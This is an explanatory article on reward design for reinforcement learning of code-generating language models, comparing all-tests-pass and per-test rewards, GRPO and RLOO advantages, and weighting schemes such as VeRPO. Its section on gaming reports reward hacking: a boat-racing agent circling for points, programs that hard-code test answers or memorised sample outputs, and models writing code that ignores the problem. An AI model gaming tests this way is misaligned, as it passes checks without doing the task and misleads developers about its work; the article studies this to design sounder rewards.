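# Reward design for reinforcement learning on code generation: per-test rewards, penalties and code-complexity bonuses

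## How a coding model is rewarded during training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to write by imitating existing text. The method suits code because a computer can check a program by running it and comparing the output with the right answer.

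The reward is a number used in a formula that adjusts the network's internal weights. Reward design means choosing what that number is based on. For code, it is usually based on test results, but researchers disagree about how to combine several results into one number and whether to include anything besides tests.

### One round of training

A language model builds a text out of tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. At every point it gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying these along the way gives a probability for any complete program. The model in this role is the policy: a rule that assigns each possible program a probability. One round of training runs like this:

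1. The training software picks a task, which consists of a description in words and a test suite (a set of inputs with their expected results).
2. The policy writes a group of programs for that one task. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the programs differ. Each attempt is a rollout.
3. An isolated environment runs every program on the test inputs and records which results match.
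4. The reward function turns each program's record into a single number.
5. The software compares each program's reward with the rewards of the rest of the group. The outcome of that comparison is the program's advantage.
6. The software shifts the model's weights slightly, so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and programs with a negative advantage less so.

Even an academic training run can generate nearly 800,000 programs. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems before every weight update, and made 768 updates per run.

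In step six, the software finds, for each program, the direction to move the weights that raises log π(y | x) fastest, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to program y on task x. It multiplies that direction by the program's advantage and averages the results over the group. A program with an advantage of +2 counts twice as much as one with +1, and a program with an advantage of 0 doesn't count at all. In the standard setup, every token of a program gets the same advantage, so if a program has forty good lines and one wrong one, a negative advantage lowers the probability of all forty-one.

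Coding agents, which edit whole software projects over many steps, are trained with the same loop, but each rollout is much longer. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a training setup for agents that also operate a screen, one rollout is a whole development episode. When the episode ends, the setup copies the agent's permitted edits onto a clean version of the project, rebuilds the application and runs the tests. The result is the single reward for the whole episode.

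### Two ways to turn tests into a reward

Suppose the test suite has m tests, and let sⱼ be 1 if the program returns the expected result on test j and 0 if it doesn't. The pass rate is

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine out of ten tests earns 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward.

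Both rewards depend on the quality of the test suite. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that the binary reward is reliable only when the suite is complete and its expected outputs are correct. Under either definition, a wrong program that passes every test receives the full reward.

Researchers also need a measure for the finished model, and for that they mostly use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it they draw n programs, count the c that pass everything, and compute

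pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If 2 programs out of 16 are correct, pass@1 is 12.5%, while pass@8 is about 77%. The two figures answer different questions. Pass@1 shows how often the model gets a task right on a single try, and pass@k for a large k shows which tasks it can solve at all if someone is willing to sample repeatedly. A reward can improve one and harm the other. Note that pass@k gives no partial credit, so even a model trained on pass rates faces an all-or-nothing examination at the end.

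### From reward to advantage

Why not use the raw reward in step six? One could, but the updates would be noisy. If every program for an easy task earns about 0.9, then raw rewards raise the probability of all of them, good and bad alike, and the useful differences drown. Subtracting a baseline, meaning an estimate of what the policy normally earns on that task, removes the common part. An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It takes the baseline from the group. With G programs and rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of program i is

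Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

A close relative is REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought from earlier work into language-model training. It compares each program with the mean of the *other* programs and does not divide:

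Aᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 programs

Leaving the program out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, so over many samples the updates average out to the true direction of improvement. Subtracting the full group mean instead only rescales the advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves in two lines that Rᵢ − μ is always exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, so a slightly different step size makes up for the difference. The main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by σ.

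### A worked example

Four programs attempt a task with ten tests. They pass 9, 5, 5 and 1.

Under the binary reward, all four programs earn 0. The mean is therefore 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the computation used to write and run them. The standard deviation σ is also 0, so in practice the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Under the pass-rate reward, the four programs receive 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, so σ is about 0.28. The GRPO advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the RLOO advantages are +0.53, 0, 0 and −0.53. Both methods make the program that passes nine tests more likely and the one that passes a single test less likely.

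Now a fifth program joins the group and passes all ten tests.

| Tests passed | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | +1.24 | +0.500 | 1 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.93 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.31 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
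| 1 | 0.1 | −1.55 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The binary reward now produces a nonzero update, and it makes only the correct program more likely. The pass-rate reward also makes the program with nine passes more likely, almost as strongly as the correct one, while the binary reward makes it less likely, exactly as strongly as the program that fails nearly every test. Much of the argument about partial credit is over whether such a near miss should become more or less likely. The advantage of the two programs with five passes has also changed, from 0 to −0.31, even though the programs are the same, because an advantage is measured relative to the other programs in the group.

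Dividing by σ removes the size of the spread in rewards, which matters for partial credit. Had the first four programs passed 6, 5, 5 and 4 tests, their GRPO advantages would still have been +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whereas RLOO would have shrunk the first and last to +0.13 and −0.13. Under GRPO, a one-test difference can therefore produce as large an advantage as a four-test difference, if it is the only difference in the group. Division also changes how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with binary rewards and large groups, a small increase in the success rate on a task the model solves 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight it would get on a task the model solves half the time. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system for training coding agents, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ.

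### Sparse and dense rewards

The group of four is an example of a sparse reward, one that is the same for nearly all attempts. A dense reward varies between attempts. Sparse rewards slow training in ordinary reinforcement learning. With group-based advantages, they waste computing time more directly, because, as *WEAVE* (2026) points out, a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to training. The same problem arises when a task is so easy that every program passes.

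If the policy solves a task with probability p, all G programs in a group receive the same binary reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When the model solves a task one time in twenty, this happens in about two out of three groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for a small open model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. With groups of 64, 17% still would, partly because more sampling doesn't help on problems that the model always or never solves. Partial credit rarely applies to these problems because their answers are either right or wrong.

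A failed program usually leaves a record of individual test results, so the reward can give partial credit. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses the pass rate as the reward and adds 0.2 for passing every test. Switching from a binary reward raised the share of tasks with varying rewards from 49% to 86%. Li and colleagues also found the pass rate to be dense in practice, with three or more distinct values in 77.5% of the groups where rewards differed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead keeps the binary reward, discards groups whose rewards are all the same, and samples new ones. This requires more sampling, 3.5 times as much in a simulation by Bay and Yearick.

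Density says only that there is a signal. Whether the signal leads towards correct programs is a separate matter.

### Adding terms to the reward

Designers who find the binary reward too crude add to it in three ways. The most common is to give credit for each test passed. In the simplest version, the reward is the pass rate, the fraction of tests that the code passes.

A program that the computer cannot parse and a program that runs but fails every test both get a reward of zero from the tests, as Ouyang, Qian and colleagues note in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026). Penalties for broken code distinguish the two. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), a program that fails a test gets 0, an answer without the function that the tests call gets −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.5.

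Quality bonuses reward properties other than correctness, such as speed, low complexity or few warnings from a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it). In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) built an analyser that scores each program's quality from 0 to 1 and used the score in training.

The usual way to join such terms is a weighted sum:

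R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Robeyns and Aitchison used a sum that weighted correct formatting at 0.2, the pass rate at 0.3 and quality at 0.5. A well-formatted program that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.3 earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has a perfect quality score earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, so the formula ranks the failing program higher. Training won't necessarily produce such failing programs, since a program that is both clean and correct earns more still, but a plain sum doesn't prevent it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that fixed sums are common and advised against any sum in which other terms can make up for failed tests.

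The weights are also a poor guide to what a model will learn. Because the advantage subtracts the group mean, a term that is the same for every program in the group cancels out, whatever its weight. Once every program has the right format, the 0.2 for formatting has no effect. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. First, if one goal is much easier than the others, the model often improves mainly on that goal, even when its weight is small. Second, GRPO's division by σ can erase the difference between meeting one goal and meeting two. For example, if two programs are scored on two yes-or-no terms worth 1 each, rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2.

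One method normalises each reward term separately before adding them up. A simpler method sets a condition, so that the model receives the easier reward only if the harder one has reached a set threshold. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* uses such a condition for its speed bonus. Programs that pass all tests score between 1.0 and 2.0 depending on how fast they run, so a slow correct program always scores higher than a fast wrong one.

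### Gaming, and the two disputes

Training increases a model's reward, which is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing what the task asks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which a system learned to play a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

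The equivalent in code is to write the test answers into the program. One task in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) requires a function that decides whether one list occurs inside another, and has three tests. An honest solution compares the lists, while a gaming solution checks whether the input matches one of the three test cases and returns the stored answer if it does. The gaming solution passes every test and earns the full reward under both definitions, but is no use on any other input.

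The first dispute is about partial success. A policy that always passes nine tests out of ten averages 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary reward. A policy that passes all ten half the time and none the other half averages 0.5 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite order, and researchers disagree about whether rewarding partial success helps a model learn to pass every test or encourages shortcuts that never will. The second dispute is about the quality bonus. Its supporters want code that people can read and maintain, which tests don't measure. Its critics doubt that the available metrics measure it either, including the most familiar one, cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a program plus one.

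## The case for paying only when every test passes

The argument for a binary reward is that a program that fails any test is wrong. A sorting function that mishandles repeated values is wrong even if nine tests out of ten contain no repeats. *RefineRL* (2026) notes that Codeforces, a contest website, and the ICPC, a contest for university teams, also give credit only to solutions that pass every test, but it rejects that rule for training.

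A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Average the binary reward over all the programs a policy might write for a task, and the result is the probability that a program passes the whole suite. That is pass@1, measured on the training tests, so the binary reward trains the model on the same quantity that researchers later use to judge it. The average pass rate, q, is a different quantity. A program fails m(1 − q) of its m tests on average, and the probability of failing at least one test can't be larger than that average, so

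P(all m tests pass) ≥ 1 − m(1 − q)

Let q be the average fraction of tests a program passes. With ten tests and q = 0.99, at least 90% of the programs must be fully correct. With ten tests and q = 0.9, none are guaranteed to be, because every program might fail exactly one test. The same is true with a hundred tests and q = 0.99. A policy that always passes every test maximizes both the per-test reward and the all-tests reward, but the two rewards reinforce different behavior while the model is still far from that policy.

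People who favour the binary reward doubt that passing more tests usually means a program is closer to being correct, which would justify partial credit. Tests check only a sample of inputs, and many of those can be easy. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "no" passes every test whose answer is no, even though it contains no part of a solution.

### DeepCoder's reasons, and common practice

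In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model from Together AI and the Berkeley-based project Agentica. The team trained it on about 24,000 problems with a modified GRPO. The reward was binary, so a program that passed only K of the N sampled tests received no reward rather than K/N.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the team wanted to stop the model from learning two tricks. One is to print memorised answers to public tests, which is possible because contest problems usually show a few sample inputs with their answers. If three of a problem's 15 tests are public samples, the pass-rate reward gives 0.2 to a program that only stores those three answers. The other trick is to handle simple edge cases, such as an empty list, without solving the main problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* describes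 the concern more generally, as a risk that partial rewards lead to reward hacking. This happened with a cruder form of partial credit in *Agnostics* (2025), where a flat reward for wrong programs that ran without errors led models to write programs that ignored the problem.

DeepLearning.AI's *Open, Compact Code Generator* explains that the team used only the 15 hardest tests for each problem, judged by input length, because long test suites take time to run. The team also set a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. Long inputs support the aim of the reward because they tend to expose slow methods and programs that only handle trivial cases.

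An all-or-nothing rule also gives a correct program no reward if even one test has the wrong expected output. Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests in some existing datasets produced misleading rewards and made training unstable, so they kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains on artificially generated problems and tests, reports that 5.27% of test labels are wrong. If such errors were independent across tests, a correct program would fail at least one of ten tests about 42% of the time. *X-Coder* uses the pass rate as its reward, so a wrong label changes a program's score slightly instead of reducing it to zero.

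DeepCoder's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, was 60.6%, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. Other open projects from the same period also used binary rewards:

- *ACECODER* (2025) converts the pass rate to 1 or 0, and likens this rule to the rewards behind the models Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1.
- Three reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describe rewards that pay only for passing all tests. The last of them gives the same reason as the DeepCoder team, "to avoid potential reward hacking".
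- Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 for anything else. With GRPO's advantage formula this is equivalent to paying 1 and 0, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by σ gives the same advantages on either scale.

Not every paper uses the binary reward. *X-Coder* and *RefineRL* both give credit for partial success. The binary reward's popularity shows that it can train capable models, but a controlled comparison is needed to tell whether partial credit would have trained better ones.

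### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the reward. They used three base models with 4 to 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not. They trained all three with GRPO, and the DeepSeek model also with RLOO.

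The training set had 3,521 problems, 880 from LiveCodeBench and 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset, a collection from the practice website LeetCode. Each run made 768 updates and went through the training set about 14 times. The test set had 403 newer problems from the same two sources. Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and used each batch of programs for only one update, so that corrections for outdated data could not affect the comparison.

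The table gives the results over all test problems, in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

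The two rewards produced pass@1 scores within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, with Qwen3-4B, the binary reward's score was 2.2 points higher.

The pass-rate reward sped up early learning. With the DeepSeek model under GRPO, it was clearly ahead at first, but the binary run caught up. Under RLOO, its early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from GRPO's division by σ, which can enlarge the advantages of partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

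Partial credit compares less favorably on pass@16, where the binary reward came out ahead in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. One would expect the opposite, because the main attraction of partial credit is that it gives the model something to learn from on tasks it can't yet solve, which should widen the range of tasks it can solve in 16 tries. The gaps amount to a small number of tasks, though. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, 15 test problems were solved only by the binary-trained model and 8 only by the pass-rate-trained model. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to fall either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The four comparisons point the same way, but they aren't independent because they share the same test problems. They are good evidence that the pass-rate reward brought no lasting gain in this setup, but weak evidence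 that it did harm.

Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gives more weight to harder tests, an idea they took from Xiaomi's MiMo model:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Three models of different strength wrote programs for each task, and the weight of each test depended on how often those programs passed it. The hardest third of each task's tests, those with the lowest pass rates, got the largest weights. With this weighted reward, the model scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than with the plain pass rate as the reward.

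The second refinement uses the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates, to keep the fast start, and the binary reward for the remaining 512, to avoid the misleading signal later. Sun and colleagues had used the same order on synthetic tasks in their DELTA experiments. This schedule reached 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the binary reward throughout.

### Where partial credit pushes the model

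Since the pass-rate reward was dense in these runs, a lack of signal can't explain the result. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates, using a single trial update whose effect they could measure:

1. They took a model from an early stage of a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward and looked for tasks on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. Partial credit should help most here, since the binary reward gives no signal at all.
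2. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write solutions to these tasks, and kept the 392 tasks for which they found a program that passed every test. That program served as a reference and played no part in the actual training.
3. They computed the GRPO advantages of the 16 programs from their pass rates and made one small update to the weights.
4. They measured how the update changed the probability of the reference program.

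The measure in the last step is

Δ = log π_new(y* | x) − log π_old(y* | x)

where y* is the reference program, and π_old and π_new are the policy before and after the update. If Δ is positive, the update made this correct program more likely.

The values of Δ clustered tightly around zero. Li and colleagues then added a rewritten version of the reference program to each group, gave it a reward of 1 and repeated the update. This time Δ shifted noticeably upwards with either reward.

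The probe explains why the extra signal helped so little, but it doesn't show that the signal was harmful. When no program in the group is correct, the binary reward leaves the model unchanged and its Δ is exactly zero, so a value near zero for the pass-rate reward is hardly worse. The test with an added solution is also easy to pass, since an update that favours a rewritten copy of a program will tend to favour the original too. Δ tracks only one correct program, written by a different model, so an update could make some other correct program more likely without raising Δ.

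To find out why the updates were so weak, Li and colleagues repeated the trial update with one program at a time and plotted the results for 20 randomly chosen tasks. In many groups, some programs moved the model towards the reference solution and others moved it away, so the effects largely cancelled.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The task is to take a grid of integers and replace each number with the product of all the others, modulo 12345 (the remainder after division by 12345). One program divides very large integers, which becomes so slow that it runs out of time after passing 84% of the tests. Making it fast enough would take a different method. Another program contains a logical error and passes fewer tests, but it is closer to a working solution. The pass-rate reward ranks the slow program higher. If the group's average reward lies between the two, the slow program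 gets a positive advantage and the more promising one gets a negative advantage, so training steers the model toward the slow approach and away from the better one.

### How often the ranking goes wrong

Li and colleagues counted such cases by having DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference solution and categorize the error. They called a program helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on fitting the tests, or was too inefficient.

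Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both harmful and helpful programs in the same group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 tasks, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

In the 202 tasks not counted in the first figure, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one. Pass rate therefore carries some information about how close a program is to being correct, but it is wrong often enough to be a poor guide. The criterion for the second figure is easy to meet, since one misplaced program of each kind among 16 is enough for a task to count.

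Both figures also depend on a language model's judgments, and the original instructions told the judge each program's pass rate, which could have influenced it. Li and colleagues checked this by rewording the instructions in three ways and adding a second judge, GPT-5.4. The share of tasks with a reversed ranking stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with conflicting advantages varied much more, falling from 57% to 23% when GPT-5.4 received the original instructions and to about 22% when either judge received stricter ones. The claim that pass rate often misranks programs is therefore better supported than the claim that most groups contain conflicting updates.

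The definition of "harmful" could also inflate the count of harmful programs. Many programming tasks have several good solutions, but the judge saw only one, so it could have put a nearly correct program that uses another valid method in the "different core algorithm" category. None of the alternative instructions fully removes this problem, because the judge always compares programs with the same single reference.

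### How far the result reaches

All of these experiments used contest-style Python problems. These have short solutions and strict time limits, so approaches that look fast but cannot lead to a correct solution are fairly common. Li and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for agents working on whole software projects, where a test may correspond to a separate feature and partial success may mean more.

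The algorithms in these experiments, GRPO and RLOO, also work without a critic (PPO's second network), so the results may not carry over to training with one. The experiments kept all other settings the same for both rewards, which isolates the effect of the reward but means that neither reward had settings tuned for it. The version with weighted tests only approximated MiMo's method, because MiMo's developers had not published all the details.

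*RefineRL*, however, got better results with partial credit. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on contest problems, again with GRPO, and the model scored 64.2% on LiveCodeBench with the binary reward and 68.2% with partial credit for the tests passed before the first failure. Li and colleagues used much the same model size, algorithm and type of problem, so these can't explain the disagreement. But their form of partial credit was different, and they sampled 16 programs per problem, while *RefineRL* sampled 8. Smaller groups are more likely to contain no correct program, which puts the binary reward at a disadvantage.

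### Tasks that no attempt solves

The main drawback of the binary reward is that the model learns nothing from a task until one of its attempts passes every test. Even *Beyond Binary* (2026), which argues for partial credit, accepts that binary rewards enforce correctness, and objects only to how sparse they are.

Developers who use binary rewards have mostly responded by changing the tasks and the number of attempts. More attempts help if the model has some chance of success. If it solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 8 programs contains a correct one in about 8% of cases, a group of 16 in 15% and a group of 64 in 47%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses 16 attempts per contest problem for this reason, and 64 for tasks in software projects.

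The other response is to select tasks of suitable difficulty. The DeepCoder team filtered some of its problems by difficulty before training, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*. Selection can remove tasks that are too easy as well as those that are too hard. Nous Research found that its starting model already solved about 10,000 of 24,000 training problems on every attempt, so it could learn nothing from these either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* dropped every software task that an earlier version of the model solved in all 16 attempts, and a random 90% of those it never solved. This saves a lot of computing time, but it also removes most of the tasks the model cannot yet solve, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to make useful.

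How much is lost depends on whether partial credit would have led to solutions on those tasks. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, it rarely did. After training with GRPO, the two versions of the DeepSeek model had both solved 2,650 of the 3,521 training problems and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, one version solved 52 and the other 45. The pass-rate reward could give credit for partial solutions to the hard problems throughout training, but the model trained with it still solved nearly the same set as the other version. This result comes from one small model after 768 updates, so it doesn't rule out that partial credit could help models solve hard tasks under other conditions.

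## The case for credit for each test passed

Ten tests can produce 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, and a binary reward gives 1,023 of them the same score. Supporters of partial credit object to this because each test result is as well verified as the overall verdict, since both come from running the same program and comparing its output with the same expected answers. Using the individual results also adds little computation to training, because the tests have to run anyway.

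Near misses are common, too. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) ran Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 113 requests for new features in existing software projects. The model completed only 30 of them, but its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

Designers who want more detailed feedback could instead use a reward model, a second neural network that scores code. Its scores are predictions, so the policy can learn to write code that scores well without being correct. *Beyond Binary* compared the options on tasks that allowed several attempts and found that training with a reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while runs that used only test results stayed stable.

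Few supporters of per-test credit now defend using the plain pass rate as the reward. Some give hard tests more weight, some use partial credit only at the start of training, and some combine partial credit with a separate reward for passing every test.

### Points for subtasks

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an early design of this kind. The design follows the scoring rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that divides each problem into subtasks and awards points for each one. Training problems rarely come with subtasks, so the MiMo team sorted each problem's tests into difficulty levels, each worth a set number of points. To measure difficulty, they had several models write many programs for each problem and calculated how often those programs passed each test.

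The team tried two ways of awarding the points. The strict scheme awards a level's points only if a program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels. The soft scheme divides a level's points equally among its tests and awards a program the points for each test it passes. Suppose there are three levels worth a third of a point each, and a program passes all the easy tests, half the medium ones and all the hard ones. It earns 0.33 under the strict scheme and 0.83 under the soft one.

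The soft scheme keeps many easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones, because each level has a fixed total. The strict scheme is closer to the binary reward, since every level is all-or-nothing. *MiMo* compares both with a baseline only in a graph, which makes the size of any gain hard to judge. Li and colleagues tried an approximate version of difficulty weighting, and it did no better than the plain pass rate.

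### Why easy tests dominate

*Beyond Binary* explains more exactly how easy tests affect the pass rate. It calls the problem cardinality bias, after the mathematical term for the number of items in a set. The bias comes from how group-based algorithms compute advantages.

Let a program's reward be a weighted sum of its test results,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where sⱼ is again the program's result on test j, 1 or 0. The pass rate is the special case in which every weight is 1/m. To get the group's baseline, average this reward over all the programs. The weights are the same for every program, so the only thing left to average is sⱼ, and its average is the share of programs that pass test j. If ρⱼ stands for that share, the baseline is

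r̄ = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₘρₘ

Easy tests have ρ close to 1. When a suite contains many of them, they make up most of the baseline, and a program scores above it mainly by passing more easy tests than the other programs do.

Suppose a task has nine easy tests and one hard one. Nine of ten programs pass each easy test, and one passes the hard test, so ρ is 0.9 for the easy tests and 0.1 for the hard one. The mean pass rate is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.82, and the easy tests account for 0.81 of that. Program P passes only the nine easy tests, so its pass rate is 0.9. Program Q passes the hard test and five easy ones, so its pass rate is 0.6. Before any division by σ, P's advantage is +0.08 and Q's is −0.22. The update therefore makes Q less likely, even though it is the only program that passes the hard test.

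Subtracting the baseline from the reward shows where Q loses:

r − r̄ = w₁(s₁ − ρ₁) + w₂(s₂ − ρ₂) + … + wₘ(sₘ − ρₘ)

With equal weights, Q gains 0.09 for passing a test that only one program in ten passes, and loses 0.09 for each of the four easy tests it fails. A test that every program passes has no direct effect, because sⱼ and ρⱼ are both 1. The bias comes from tests that most programs pass and a few fail.

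Whether Q deserves the higher reward depends on what the tests check. If the hard test is the only one with a large input, Q has probably found a fast method and made a small mistake elsewhere. If the hard test has a yes-or-no answer, Q may have guessed. The argument for extra weight holds only if passing a rarely passed test is usually a sign of progress.

Easy tests dominate many suites. *Beyond Binary* measured how often programs written by the model Qwen3-8B passed each test before any training. In 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems, more than nine in ten tests had a pass rate above 0.8. The figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. Some of these problems are easy ones that the model nearly always solves, so the percentages overstate how often a few hard tests decide the outcome. But the imbalance grows during training, as tests of medium difficulty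 become easy.

### VeRPO's weights

*Beyond Binary* corrects the bias with a method called VeRPO (verifiable dense reward policy optimization). It gives test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that fewer programs pass, and the constant α sets how much more. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests whose pass rates are close to that of test j, so tests of similar difficulty have to share their influence. The tiny constant δ only prevents division by zero. To compute Nⱼ, the software adds up a term for every test k in the suite:

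Nⱼ = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² / 2h²)

Each term is 1 if the two tests have the same pass rate and falls towards 0 as their pass rates differ more. The width h controls how quickly it falls.

In the example, a narrow width makes Nⱼ equal to 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard test. With α = 1, an easy test gets a weight of exp(−0.9) / 9, or about 0.045, and the hard test gets exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. Passing the hard test is therefore worth about as much as passing 20 easy ones. The table shows the results for both programs with these weights and with weights that depend on difficulty but leave out Nⱼ. The advantages are again rewards minus the group mean.

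| Weighting | P's reward | P's advantage | Q's reward | Q's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 0.90 | +0.08 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty only | 3.66 | +0.28 | 2.94 | −0.45 |
| VeRPO | 0.41 | −0.05 | 1.13 | +0.67 |

Weighting by difficulty alone leaves P ahead because each of the nine easy tests still counts. The training runs used a larger α of 2, which puts Q slightly ahead even without Nⱼ, but the problem returns with a bigger suite. *Beyond Binary* gives an example with 100 tests that 95% of programs pass and one test that 20% pass. A program that passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one gets an advantage of −0.21 from difficulty weights alone and +0.53 from the full formula.

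VeRPO also keeps a binary reward for passing the whole suite. It uses a separate baseline for each of the two parts and adds the resulting advantages. It does not divide by σ. In the version with several attempts, the policy can try up to four times and sees its test results after each attempt. Each attempt earns its own partial credit. The binary reward shrinks by 5% with every attempt, so success on the first try earns 0.95 and success on the fourth earns about 0.81.

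### How much VeRPO gained

The VeRPO team trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems from TACO, with ten rollouts per problem, and compared the result with ordinary GRPO and a binary reward. VeRPO's average pass@1 over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher with a single attempt per problem and 3.12 points higher with up to four attempts. The largest gain was on a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces, where pass@1 rose from 31.61% to 40.44%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 3.53 points on average.

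The team also took the method apart. These are the Codeforces results with up to four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 29.41 |
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 31.61 |
| Binary, with VeRPO's other settings | 34.68 |
| Difficulty weights | 35.23 |
| Plain pass rate or difficulty weights, plus the binary reward | 35.1 to 35.8 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's weights, plus the binary reward | 40.44 |

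Replacing the binary reward with the plain pass rate made the model worse on these problems, even though it gave far more groups a usable signal. On the other benchmarks, the differences were small and neither reward was consistently better. VeRPO's weights beat the binary reward on Codeforces without any separate credit for full success, and adding that credit gained almost three more points.

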